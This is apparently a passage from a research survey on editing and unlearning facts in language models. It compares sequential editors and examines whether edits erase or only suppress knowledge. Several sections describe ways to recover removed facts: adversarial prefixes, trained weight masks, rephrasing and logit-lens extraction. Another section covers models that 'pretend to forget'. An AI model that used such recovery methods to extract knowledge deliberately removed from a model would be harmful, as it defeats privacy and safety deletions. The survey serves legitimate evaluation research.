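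The weight norms kept growing, but more slowly. In layer 4, the first layer edited, the norm rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 193 after 5,000 and 212 after 10,000. In the other four edited layers, it rose by between 4% and 12% over the same range. This is consistent with a constant upper bound, although the norm in layer 4 had not yet levelled off.

Liu and colleagues also compared the rule with other sequential editors after 6,000 edits to Llama3-8B. On CounterFact, batch-equivalent MEMIT succeeded on 96.4% of edits, while HSE, which also protects earlier keys, succeeded on 64.6%. SimIE, the approximation to an ideal editor, succeeded on 98.8% after 300 edits but failed completely by 6,000. On ZsRE, HSE did about as well as batch-equivalent MEMIT (97.8% against 97.7%), so the size of the advantage depends on the dataset.

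Because the main experiments fix every key and target value in advance, the 10,000 steps mainly test whether rounding errors spoil the calculation. In the harder test, which uses dependent layers and targets from the current model, the editor succeeded on 93.8% of 10,000 CounterFact edits, compared with 92.1% for the corresponding batch edit. Locality was almost the same (8.3% against 8.5%).

The batch-equivalent editor took 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit, but this was the recursive version, which accumulates rounding errors. The more accurate version must invert the matrix again each time it produces new weights. Inversion accounts for 8 to 10 of the hours in the standard editors, so an operator who needs updated weights after every edit may lose most of the time saved.

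### HoReN

Storing edits outside the weights avoids accumulated weight changes, but the model must then find the right entry for each prompt. GRACE does this badly for rephrased questions. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) keeps GRACE's codebook but changes how it matches prompts to entries.

GRACE measures the distance between the prompt's hidden state and each stored key. HoReN instead scales these vectors to length 1 and compares only their directions, because the length of a hidden state depends largely on the prompt's wording and length. With 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B on ZsRE, this change raised generalization from 0.07 to 0.33.

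Before it looks for a match, HoReN also moves the prompt's vector $q$ slightly towards the keys it most resembles:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{20\,q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{20\,q\cdot k_j}}, \qquad q' = \text{normalize}\Big(0.9\,q + 0.1\,\text{normalize}\big(\textstyle\sum_i p_i k_i\big)\Big)$$

The $k_i$ are the stored keys, and the weights $p_i$ favour the keys closest to $q$. Suppose that a reworded question about Michael Jordan's sport has a similarity of 0.78 to the stored key, and that the codebook accepts matches above 0.80. If nearly all the weight falls on that key, the step raises the similarity to

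$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.78 + 0.1}{\sqrt{0.81 + 0.01 + 0.18 \times 0.78}} \approx 0.82$$

and the question now finds its entry. An unrelated prompt resembles no key in particular, so the step should hardly change its best match. This second change raised generalization from 0.33 to 0.93. HoReN takes only one step, because repeated steps would pull every prompt towards some stored key, related or not.

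The next table compares editors on ZsRE, using Llama-3.1-8B. The overall score is the geometric mean of the other three measures, so one very low value lowers it sharply. Locality here means agreement with the unedited model, so a perfect score is 1.

| Editor | Reliability, generalization, locality after 1,000 edits | Overall after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 / 0.05 / 1.00 | about 0.37 |
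| WISE | 0.62 / 0.59 / 0.99 | 0.51 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.97 / 0.92 / 0.74 | 0.08 |
| UltraEdit | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.54 | 0.67 |
| HoReN | 0.99 / 0.93 / 0.99 | at least 0.93 |

AlphaEdit's overall score fell abruptly, from 0.82 after 2,000 edits to 0.10 after 5,000, as locality dropped from 0.65 to 0.03. HoReN still scored above 0.89 on all three measures after 50,000 edits, when it had added about 204 million parameters, or 2.5% of the model's size. Results on other models were similar, except that generalization was only 0.66 on GPT-OSS-20B after 10,000 edits. On that model, HoReN had to work on an attention layer because the feed-forward layers have a different structure.

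If a fact changes twice, HoReN may later retrieve the outdated answer. When a new edit matches an old entry but has a different answer, HoReN keeps the old entry and adds a second one, and the two keys may be almost identical. Fang, Xie and Ran leave such conflicts for future work. HoReN is also limited as an unlearning method because, as with GRACE, the original weights still contain the fact.

### UltraEdit and localised fine-tuning

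UltraEdit calculates its weight changes directly instead of training, and scales them with running statistics. In Fang, Xie and Ran's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, its locality fell from 0.69 after 100 edits to 0.54 after 1,000 and 0.42 after 10,000, by which point more than half of the unrelated answers had changed. This gradual decline is easier to manage than AlphaEdit's sudden failure, because regular tests would reveal it while the model still works.

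Fine-tuning is the oldest alternative, and its reputation depends heavily on the order of training. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on one edit at a time, with new LoRA weights for each, success was zero after 300 edits. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) instead trains one layer on the whole set of edits in shuffled groups, over several passes. This method, LocFT-BF, reached almost 100% reliability on 3,000 edits in later tests. The two setups differ in more than training order, but the gap between their results resembles the one between sequential and batch MEMIT.

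The weakness of LocFT-BF is locality. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, attribute this to the usual training loss, which rewards any change that makes the new answer more likely, including a reshuffling of all the other answers. Their loss has three parts. For each token of the new answer, with probability $p$, it is

$$\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) + 0.6\,D_{\text{KL}}(q_0\,\|\,q)$$

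plus a third term that keeps the model's predictions within the prompt itself close to the original ones. The first term stops pushing once $p$ reaches $\alpha$, which they set to 0.85. In the second, $q$ is the distribution over all tokens except the new answer, rescaled to sum to one, and $q_0$ is the same distribution in the original model. The new answer can therefore become more likely without changing how the model ranks the alternatives.

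The table gives their results for Llama3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 edits. The four percentages are reliability, generalization, locality and general ability. Locality is again relative to the unedited model. General ability is an average over five tasks and was 62% before editing.

| Editor | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 80 / 59 / 16 / 25 | 83 / 75 / 36 / 35 |
| UltraEdit | 36 / 19 / 6 / 61 | 63 / 56 / 35 / 61 |
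| LocFT-BF | 100 / 56 / 2 / 42 | 100 / 89 / 51 / 62 |
| KLOD | 100 / 47 / 45 / 61 | 100 / 87 / 86 / 61 |

KLOD had by far the best locality on both datasets. On CounterFact, this somewhat reduced generalization, and the edits still changed more than half of the unrelated answers. Most of that locality came from the term for the other tokens, since locality fell from 45% to 9% without it. AlphaEdit was applied in batches of 100 edits and still succeeded on most of them, but the model had already lost more than half of its general ability on CounterFact. Fang, Xie and Ran saw AlphaEdit collapse between 2,000 and 5,000 edits on a similar model, so 3,000 edits probably falls in the middle of the decline.

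Jeong and colleagues then increased the number of ZsRE edits to 150,000. KLOD's reliability was still about 90%, but its locality fell from over 85% to about 60%. Locality was about 30% for LocFT-BF and about 10% for UltraEdit.

KLOD describes this as sequential editing, but it trained on all the edits together. The result shows that a single layer can take in 150,000 facts at once, but not that the model would still work after 150,000 separate updates. Adding a new fact with the same procedure would require retraining on the whole set, which would take about 23 hours at the 0.55 seconds per edit measured on 3,000 ZsRE facts.

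KLOD's preservation term would also be a problem for unlearning, because the old answer is one of the alternatives it preserves. Suppose the original model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.90 and the new answer 0.01. If training raises the new answer to 0.85 and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, "basketball" keeps 0.15 × 0.90/0.99, or about 0.14, so the model would still reveal the old answer in about one of every seven sampled replies. Setting $\alpha$ close to 1 would reduce this leak, but it lowered locality from 45% to 19% in Jeong and colleagues' tests on CounterFact. A more direct solution would be to exclude the old answer from the preserved distribution, as FASD's mask does for its teacher's distribution.

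### Realistic updates and free generation

Most scores for edited models come from *teacher forcing*, in which the test supplies the correct beginning of the answer and checks whether the model predicts each next token. Suppose the new answer is "New York City" but the model would reply "Los Angeles". The test marks the first token wrong, then supplies "New", and the model can easily complete "York City". It gets two tokens out of three right, although its own reply would have been wrong. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) showed that this practice can overstate how well editing works. Jeong and colleagues use teacher forcing for their main results, so the 90% reliability after 150,000 edits may not mean that the model would generate 90% of the answers correctly by itself. They report similar behaviour when the model generates its own answers, but in a smaller supplementary test.

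Singh measured the gap for single edits to GPT-J. By EasyEdit's score, 141 of 147 CounterFact edits with WISE were successful, but the new answer appeared in only 98 of the generated replies. GRACE, which has near-perfect reliability in other tests, produced none of the new answers. ROME and MEMIT succeeded in 84% of cases and AlphaEdit in 89%. Because these were single edits, part of the shortfall exists before any edits accumulate.

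Singh also found that one setting in the EasyEdit library restores the original weights before the library returns the model, so any text generated afterwards comes from the unedited model. A mistake of this kind could also explain why Hossain and Kagal got unedited replies from WISE.

The facts in the usual datasets are also unrealistic. WikiBigEdit (2025) uses real changes in Wikidata, and its locality questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts, so they are a stricter test of whether an editor can tell similar questions apart. Fang, Xie and Ran applied up to 3,000 of these edits to Llama-3.1-8B. HoReN's reliability stayed near 0.99, but its generalization was about 0.76. Its locality was between 0.63 and 0.68, compared with 0.99 on ZsRE. AlphaEdit's locality on WikiBigEdit was between 0.17 and 0.27. HoReN's near-perfect locality on ZsRE therefore depends partly on how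 different the unrelated questions are from the edited facts.

Long answers are harder still. After 500 edits whose target answers were several sentences long, HoReN's replies to the edited questions had a ROUGE-1 score of only 0.40 against the target text. UnKE, an editor designed for such passages, scored 0.22, but HoReN's score was still far below the 0.99 reliability on short facts.

An updated fact should also change what follows from it. Singh tested ROME and AlphaEdit on RippleEdits, a benchmark of such consequences, with one edit at a time. On GPT-J, ROME scored 0.13 and AlphaEdit 0.14, compared with 0.07 for the unedited model and 0.40 when the prompt contained the new fact. On Qwen2.5-7B, neither editor differed much from the unedited model. Improving an editor's performance over long sequences would preserve these shallow edits without extending them to the facts that follow from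 them.

### Query merging

Ordinary editing needs a separate answer for each fact, but Li and colleagues noticed that an unlearned model can answer many different questions with "I don't know." Their *query merging* joins several forget questions into one text and edits the model to respond to it with a single refusal. With five questions per edit, 80 questions need only 16 edits. They tried this with ROME and MEMIT because both had ruined the model when every question had its own edit.

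The experiment used Llama2-7B and the same world facts as before. The table shows, in order, ROUGE-1 on the forget set, ROUGE-1 on the retain set, and the combined score, which is (1 − forget) + retain and ideally equals 2.

| Questions per edit | Edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.004 / 0.009 / 1.005 | 0.003 / 0.000 / 0.997 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.011 / 0.006 / 0.995 | 0.000 / 0.000 / 1.000 |
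| 4 | 20 | 0.018 / 0.418 / 1.400 | 0.073 / 0.705 / 1.632 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.045 / 0.667 / 1.622 | 0.054 / 0.700 / 1.646 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.139 / 0.678 / 1.539 | 0.308 / 0.789 / 1.481 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.612 / 0.791 / 1.179 | 0.587 / 0.827 / 1.240 |

Both editors did best with five questions per edit. In the text, Li and colleagues give MEMIT's best score as 1.632, but their detailed results show that it scored 1.632 with four questions per edit and 1.646 with five. For comparison, AlphaEdit scored 1.636 without merging, gradient difference scored 1.596 and DPO scored 1.123.

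Merging questions into fewer edits does less damage, so the retain score rises from almost zero to about 0.8 down the table. But each edit then covers a longer text, and the model forgets less. With ten questions per edit, it still gave much of the old information. ROME's results also fit Singh's finding that the method collapses by the 25th edit, since the model was usable after 16 edits, badly damaged after 20 and ruined after 40.

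The number of edits can't fully explain MEMIT's retain scores. Li and colleagues measured a score of 0.21 after 20 separate edits, one per question, and 0.71 after 20 merged edits covering 80 questions. Merging may help because a long list of questions makes a refusal easier to produce, so each edit needs a smaller change. This would also explain why forgetting weakens as the text grows.

Surprisingly, one edit removes five answers, even though ROME writes a single key, taken from one position in the text, and the five questions usually concern different subjects. The unedited model scored 0.82 on the dataset, so if each edit removed only one answer, 64 of the 80 answers would remain and the forget score would be about 0.66. ROME scored 0.045. Scores were also low when the questions were reworded, at 0.033 for ROME and 0.041 for MEMIT. The edits clearly affected the other questions but left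 the retain set mostly intact. Li and colleagues don't explain how, so it is hard to predict whether merging would work on other data.

The ranking is also less certain than it looks. With 80 questions, one fully changed reply moves the forget score by 0.0125, more than the difference between merged MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The best merge size was chosen on the same questions used for the final scores, which favours the merged editors. Gradient difference scored 1.596 with a forget set of 80 questions and 1.775 with 100, so its place behind the merged editors may not hold at other sizes.

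### How far merging can go

Merging queries reduces the number of edits by a constant factor but doesn't remove the cause of the damage. With five questions per edit, 1,000 forget questions would need 200 edits, and both editors had ruined the model by 40 edits. Keeping to 16 edits would require merging about 63 questions per edit, when ten were already too many. The test also used only 80 questions, far fewer than the thousands of edits in the tests of batch-equivalent editing, HoReN and KLOD.

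Merging requires the questions to be available together, in which case MEMIT could also edit all 80 in one ordinary batch. Batch editing worked far better than separate edits in Wang and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues didn't report results for a single batch of 80 refusals, so their experiment doesn't show that MEMIT needs merging. If requests arrive one by one, the operator must either delay them until there are enough to merge or edit them separately and lose the benefit of merging.

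The shared refusal also conflicts with Li and colleagues' other proposal, which has the model write a separate refusal for each question. A refusal that names *Pride and Prejudice* doesn't suit a question about the capital of Singapore, and one that names all five subjects doesn't suit any of the questions. Merging therefore works best with stock refusals, which human raters in their study found less connected to the question. Grouping questions by person would reduce the conflict, since "I have no information about Jasper Norwood" fits any question about him. But it would also make the model more likely to refuse questions about him that it should still answer.

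Ordinary model editing can't merge queries into a single edit, because no single answer would be correct for both, for example, a new sport for Michael Jordan and a new capital for a country.

### MEMIT-Merge

*MEMIT-Merge* (2025) combines edits in a different way and can keep a separate answer for each question. It deals with several facts about one subject, which share a key in MEMIT. Suppose that Jordan's key is $k$, that value $v_1$ would give his new sport and that $v_2$ would give his new birthplace. MEMIT's errors for the two edits add up to

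$$\|Wk - v_1\|^2 + \|Wk - v_2\|^2 = 2\left\|Wk - \frac{v_1+v_2}{2}\right\|^2 + \frac12\|v_1-v_2\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so MEMIT's target is effectively the average of the two values. That average wasn't optimized to produce a correct answer and may produce neither of the two intended answers.

MEMIT-Merge instead searches for one value that makes the model answer all the questions about the subject correctly. This works because a value can carry several properties of a subject, and attention in later layers selects the one relevant to the prompt. The key then has a single target, so the calculation no longer contains a conflict.

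To make the model forget Jordan's sport but remember his birthplace, an editor could include both questions in the search, pairing the sport question with a refusal and the birthplace question with its true answer. Query merging can't make this distinction because it uses a single refusal for the merged text.

But MEMIT-Merge resolves conflicts only between facts in the same batch. If a request about Jordan's salary arrives a month later, his key already has a value that encodes the earlier edits. The editor must then include the earlier facts in the new search or risk overwriting them, so it needs a record of them. For unlearning, that record would list the information someone asked to have removed.

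## Evidence from inside edited models

Scoring a model's answers can't show whether an edit caused *erasure*, where the stored fact is gone, or *suppression*, where the fact is still in the weights but the model no longer recalls it in response to ordinary prompts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* adds a level between them, where the fact has faded from the model's internal states but is still partly recoverable.

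Some unlearning methods deliberately suppress a fact rather than remove it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, explains that full removal often means changing every parameter and is hard to guarantee. But a clever prompt or further training may bring a suppressed fact back. Researchers examine the model's hidden states and weights to find out whether an edit has removed a fact or only suppressed it.

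### Reading hidden states as words

Researchers call the hidden state the *residual stream* when they follow it from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The *logit lens* applies this final step early, to the hidden state $h$ of a middle layer:

$$P_{\text{lens}}(t \mid h) = \text{softmax}(W_U h)_t$$

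If an edited model answers "baseball" when asked about Michael Jordan's sport, but the lens gives "basketball" a high probability at layer 20, the old answer is still part of the computation. A low probability is harder to interpret, because a middle layer may represent a fact in a form that only later layers turn into a word.

### Edited models that return to the old answer

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit *superficial* if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the prompt. In the paper's example, Llama3-8B-Instruct correctly named the new US president after an edit. When the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", the model named Biden again.

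The prefixes were of three kinds: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. The table shows how often the edited Llama3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer. All three editors had a success rate of 100% on the plain prompts.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
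| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which such a prefix had already caused a reversion in a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or a third editor, so these are not failure rates for edits in general.

To trace the cause, the researchers ran the edited model on the same prompt with and without the prefix. They then copied one hidden state at a time from the run with the prefix into the run without it, and measured how the final probabilities changed. In the earlier layers, copying the state at the subject's last token made the new answer less likely. In the later layers, copying the state at the prompt's last token made the old answer more likely than the new one.

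The logit lens helps explain the first effect. At the subject's last token, where ROME and MEMIT write the edit, the prefix lowered the new answer's probability in roughly layers 5 to 15, but the old answer still ranked below the new one. The prefix therefore weakens the edit there without restoring the old fact. Attention brings in the old answer later, at the end of the prompt.

An attention module consists of several *heads*, each of which selects and copies information from earlier tokens. In the later layers, the output of certain heads, decoded with the lens, was the old answer. Xie and colleagues switched off the heads that gave the old answer a probability above 0.1. After ROME edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, this reduced the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. These heads contribute to the relapse, but the old answer remained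 more likely than the new one even without them.

Singular value decomposition splits a head's output matrix into fixed directions $u_i$, so that the head's output is the sum

$$z = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i$$

where the input determines the weights $\lambda_i$. Xie and colleagues selected the 5% of directions whose removal most reduced the old answer's probability in the lens. For one head in layer 27, these directions alone put the old answer among the five most likely tokens in 64% of cases, compared with 5% for the new answer. The selection rule favours this result, so the effect on the whole model is better evidence. Removing the directions lowered the old answer's final probability from 61% to 53%, and removing 10% of them lowered it to 49%.

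A similar pattern appeared after unlearning. Gradient ascent was used to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget one target at a time, followed by a search for strings of characters that made it answer questions it now refused. This gave 50 cases. Attention heads in the later layers again wrote the old answer, and removing the top 5% of directions reduced that answer's probability from 54% to 35%.

The experiments show how the old answer reaches the output but not where it comes from. All the prefixes in the editing tests are built around the old answer, so an attention head that copies names from the prompt would behave the same way even in a model that had lost the fact. A prefix about a third person would test this. If "Is Angela Merkel the President of the U.S.?" made the model answer "Merkel" just as often, the relapse would be weak evidence that the model still stores the fact. Xie and colleagues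 don't report such a control. The unlearning test is less open to this objection because the added string need not contain the answer, although the search for that string aimed to produce the answer.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, leave the prompt alone and change the edited weights. Their *mask* $K$ is a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix $\hat W$. Multiplying the two entry by entry, written $\hat W \odot K$, sets some weights to zero and keeps the rest. They trained a single mask across many edits with the loss

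$$\mathcal{L} = \beta D + \max(0,\ s - 0.10) + \max\left(0,\ \delta - \log\frac{P(o \mid x)}{P(o^* \mid x)}\right)$$

$D$ is the KL divergence between the outputs of the original model and the masked one, and $s$ is the share of weights removed. The last term penalises the mask unless the old answer $o$ is more likely than the new answer $o^*$ by a margin set by $\delta$.

The ROME experiment used 3,000 separate edits for training, each with its own edited matrix, and 1,700 others for testing. The MEMIT experiment used one batch of 1,000 edits for training and another for testing, and masked only the last edited layer. The table shows the results on the unseen edits.

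| Editor and model | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer preferred to new | Same top prediction as original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7% of cases. The mask also repaired some of the damage from ROME. In GPT-2 XL, editing raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7.

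The mask's success on unseen edits implies that the edits share a mechanism. If an edit about Michael Jordan depended on one set of weights and an edit about Marie Curie on another, a mask trained on the Jordan edit would remove the wrong weights for the Curie edit and leave that edit intact. The mask also worked on kinds of facts absent from its training, reversing 77% of these edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama-3.2. Some overlap is expected, since ROME always edits the same layer of a given model and uses the same matrix $C$ to shape each change.

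### Excess attention to the edited signal

Holmov and colleagues argue that the shared mechanism is excess attention. They used the logit lens to measure how much each module adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the signal at the edited layer about 35 times larger than normal (4.55 against 0.13), and attention modules in later layers added far more to the new answer's score than usual. The edited model gave the new answer an average probability of 0.87, whereas the original model had given the old answer only 0.045. In Llama-3.2, the signal at the edited layer was only modestly stronger, and the attention spike came later, in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these spikes in both models.

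In the Jordan example, the edited layer would write "baseball" so strongly at the name that later attention heads carry it to the end of the prompt, where it outweighs any "basketball" signal from the rest of the network. The network would still contain the old fact, but that fact would rarely reach the output.

However, these measurements don't show that the heads attend more to the name, because a head could attend exactly as before and copy a larger vector. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) measured attention directly and found that some heads focus too much on the subject's last token after an edit. The larger the shift in attention, the more likely the model was to give the edited answer to questions about other facts. Excess attention therefore seems real, but the study links it to errors on unrelated questions, not to the blocking of the old fact.

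Attention may not be the only thing that blocks the old fact, either. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, measured how much each module's output $c$ changes the log-probability of an answer $y$ when the model adds it to the residual stream $h$:

$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

After successful edits with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning or IKE, attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and feed-forward modules both helped suppress the old one. Holmov and colleagues, by contrast, saw little change in the feed-forward modules after the edited layer. IKE changes only the prompt, so the old fact remains in the weights. The similar pattern after ROME is therefore consistent with ROME suppressing the old fact rather than erasing it, though a model that had lost the fact might show the same pattern.

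Holmov and colleagues also ran ROME with the mask already active, and its success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights, but more than a third of the edits still worked, so the weights can't be necessary for every edit. Part of the drop may also have a simpler cause. ROME calculates its change for the full matrix, so if the mask deletes part of that change, the layer no longer returns the exact target value. Repeating the test with random masks of the same size would show how much this matters.

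### Could the mask supply the old fact?

The training loss rewards the old answers, so the mask might add them to the model instead of uncovering them. It can't do this directly for an unseen fact, such as one about Marie Curie, because a fixed pattern of zeros contains no information about that fact. But it could still learn a general bias. The 1,700 ROME test facts have only 204 different old answers, so a mask that favoured common answers, or just made edited answers less likely, would often restore the preference for the old answer.

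For a single edit that adds $\Delta$ to the original matrix $W$, the masked matrix is

$$\hat W \odot K = W \odot K + \Delta \odot K$$

The first term is the same for every edit, so the mask acts partly as a constant change to the layer. This constant change is probably a large part of the mask's effect, since only 18% of the removed weights were among those that ROME had changed most. If it supplied facts, it should also help an unedited model.

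In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) ran this test by training masks for five editors, including AlphaEdit, and applying them to the unedited models. The share of correct answers mostly fell. In GPT-2 XL, it dropped from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%, depending on the editor, so the masks don't seem to supply facts. But a trained prompt prefix raised the same score to between 23.4% and 47.0%, so whether the method itself supplies the facts is a more serious question for recovery through prompts.

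Two other studies reversed edits without training on the old answers. Holmov and colleagues reversed more than 90% of edits by zeroing the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most, which requires the original weights for comparison. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) restored the original outputs without the original weights or any details of the edit, by removing the strongest components of the edited matrix, which carry most of the edit. In both cases, the old answer has to come from what remains of the model, which is the best evidence that such edits leave the old fact recoverable.

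But the recovery rates overstate how many facts survived, because the models often got those facts wrong before they were edited. In Baser and colleagues' test, the unedited GPT-2 XL answered only about a fifth of the prompts correctly. In Holmov and colleagues' test, the unedited Llama-3.2 gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.000025, so its top prediction was almost certainly some other word. Restoring that prediction returns the model to its old behaviour without recovering a fact.

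A stricter test would use only facts that the original model can state and apply the same mask to a model that never learned them. TOFU's invented authors would suit this test because researchers can train a model without them. If the mask "recovered" their details in that model too, the answers would come from the mask or from lucky guesses. Neither mask study made this comparison.

### How an edited fact travels through the layers

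*STEAM* (Jeong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the new answer, whereas the mask experiments concern what happens to the old one. It compared each edited fact with facts the model already knew that have the same answer. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to London, one such fact is that the River Thames flows through London. The logit lens showed the answer's probability rising gradually through the layers for known facts, but jumping in the middle layers and soon levelling off for edited ones. The hidden states of the edited facts also followed a separate path from about the same point.

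The sudden jump fits with a strong signal from the edited layer. The separate path may also help explain why edited models reason poorly with new facts, since the model doesn't process the relocated tower like other things in London. To test this, Jeong and colleagues added a term to ROME's search for the new value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell}\left[1 - \cos(h^\ell, \varphi^\ell)\right]$$

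One method pulls the hidden state $h^\ell$ at each of $n$ middle layers towards $\varphi^\ell$, the average hidden state for the known facts. The score on questions that require further reasoning rose from 32.4 to 37.0 in GPT-J and from 42.8 to 45.9 in Llama 3. The gains are modest, so the separate path is probably only part of the problem.

A refusal has no set of known facts to align with in this way. The closest equivalent might be the model's hidden states for people unknown to it. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a target of this kind. Its method uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into simpler features, to move the model's representation of a known person or thing towards those of unknown ones. The replacement target is then an internal state as well as an answer.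 The paper reports forgetting in the model's internal representations, which suppression-based methods did not achieve.

### Models that "pretend to forget"

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues had earlier used the logit lens on models that could forget on request (*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral to respond to a special marker in the prompt. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model had to answer "forgot" if the marker named Paris, but still answer "Paris" if it named Japan. In both cases, the lens showed "Paris" before the final layer. When the answer was "forgot", that word appeared only at the end. Since "Paris" appeared even when the marker named Japan, the model was not just repeating the marked word. The researchers concluded that language models "pretend to forget".

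Their average results support this less clearly. They counted the layers in which the correct answer was the lens's top token and found an average of at most 0.42 layers per question. When they tuned only the last layer, the count was close to zero. Such tuning can't change what the earlier layers compute, so the low count doesn't mean those layers had lost the knowledge, and this measure can easily miss knowledge that is still there.

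The behaviour also came from fine-tuning, not from an instruction alone. With a plain instruction, the original models never answered "forgot". With five examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B answered "forgot" 90% of the time when it should have, but correctly answered only 25% of the questions it was still supposed to answer.

The study nevertheless suggests how a student could match a prompted teacher's refusals while retaining the fact. If the teacher's refusal forms only in the last layers, the student can learn to switch to a refusal there too, and a loss on the output alone may do little to change its middle layers. Running the logit lens on DUET's student, for example, could show whether the old answer still appears in the layers before the refusal forms.

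### Refusals, merged queries and long sequences

Most of this evidence comes from edits towards false facts, such as a new birthplace. ROME and MEMIT use the same formula for refusals, so a refusal edit probably also works by writing a strong signal that outweighs the old answer. It might even be easier to reverse, because edits towards many different answers have enough in common for one mask to undo most of them, and edits towards the same refusal should have more in common. Neither Holmov and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested refusal edits, so this remains a prediction.

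Studies of other unlearning methods also find suppression. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder at each layer to write out the forgotten content from the hidden states. Across three unlearning benchmarks, the content mostly remained in the hidden states, but the model's later processing had become insensitive to it. Like a trained mask, a trained decoder might learn some of the content itself. Training a decoder on a model that never saw the data would help show whether this happens.

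The layer that an unlearning method changes also matters. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used the logit lens to measure recall inside the model. Changing layer 30 barely affected recall of the forget set. Changing layer 2 damaged other knowledge, reducing recall of the retain set in German from 31% to 13%. Changing a layer that the method selected cut recall of the forget set to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi. The paper concludes that the knowledge is gone from the internal representations, but the logit lens can miss knowledge, as the test with last-layer tuning showed.

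It is less clear how query merging lets a single edit remove several answers. The refusal signal may be strong enough to affect any question that resembles part of the merged text. If so, the logit lens might still show "Jane Austen" in the middle layers when someone asks only who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. Li and colleagues scored only the model's output, so their results can't show whether the name is still there.

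Evidence suggests that long sequences of edits make the edited layers too strong, but no one has tested whether the old facts survive. Gupta and colleagues found that sequential editing of Llama3-8B increased the norms of the edited matrices more than tenfold with MEMIT and about twofold with AlphaEdit. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the vectors from edited layers grow while those from later layers shrink, so the edited layers have more influence on the residual stream. After enough edits, this extra influence could interfere with ordinary knowledge as well as the facts being edited. Holmov and colleagues' masks worked on single ROME edits and one MEMIT batch at a time, but they might not work after thousands of overlapping updates. If they failed, that would be weak evidence of erasure, because a collapsed model may be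 unable to express facts it still stores.

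## Tests that try to bring removed knowledge back

If an edit has only suppressed a fact, anything that gets past the edit should bring the fact back. Recovery tests try to get past it by changing the prompt, training the model further or storing its weights less precisely, and then count how many old answers return. Some tests only require asking the model questions, while others require access to its weights. As with trained masks, the recovery procedure might supply some of the answers itself, so the best tests control for this.

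### Facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, counted a deletion as incomplete if the old answer appeared anywhere on a short list of candidates drawn from the edited model. They reasoned that a phone number on a list of ten isn't private, since someone could try them all.

"Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?" used ROME to delete 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew, one at a time, by editing the model to answer "dummy" instead. It then tested whether the old answer appeared among 20 candidates extracted from the edited model. Extracting candidates with the logit lens, which requires access to the weights, recovered the old answer in up to 38% of cases. Rephrasing the question, which works without that access, recovered it in up to 29%. With only one guess allowed, the logit lens still recovered the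 old answer in 18% of cases.

The results depended on what the edit trained the model to do. The table shows the percentage of old answers that one of two versions of the lens test found within 20 candidates after ROME edits.

| Training target | Logit lens | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| "dummy" | 37 | 29 |
| A false answer | 99 | 20 |
| Lower probability for the true answer | 22 | 23 |
| No preferred token in the middle layers | 2 | 28 |

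After edits towards a false answer, the old answer was almost always on the lens's list. But on ZsRE the order was reversed, with the old answer listed 21% of the time after edits towards a false answer and 37% after edits towards "dummy", so neither target is safer in general. The figures may overstate how much knowledge survived, because a list of 20 can include a common answer by luck, for example when the question is about someone's native language.

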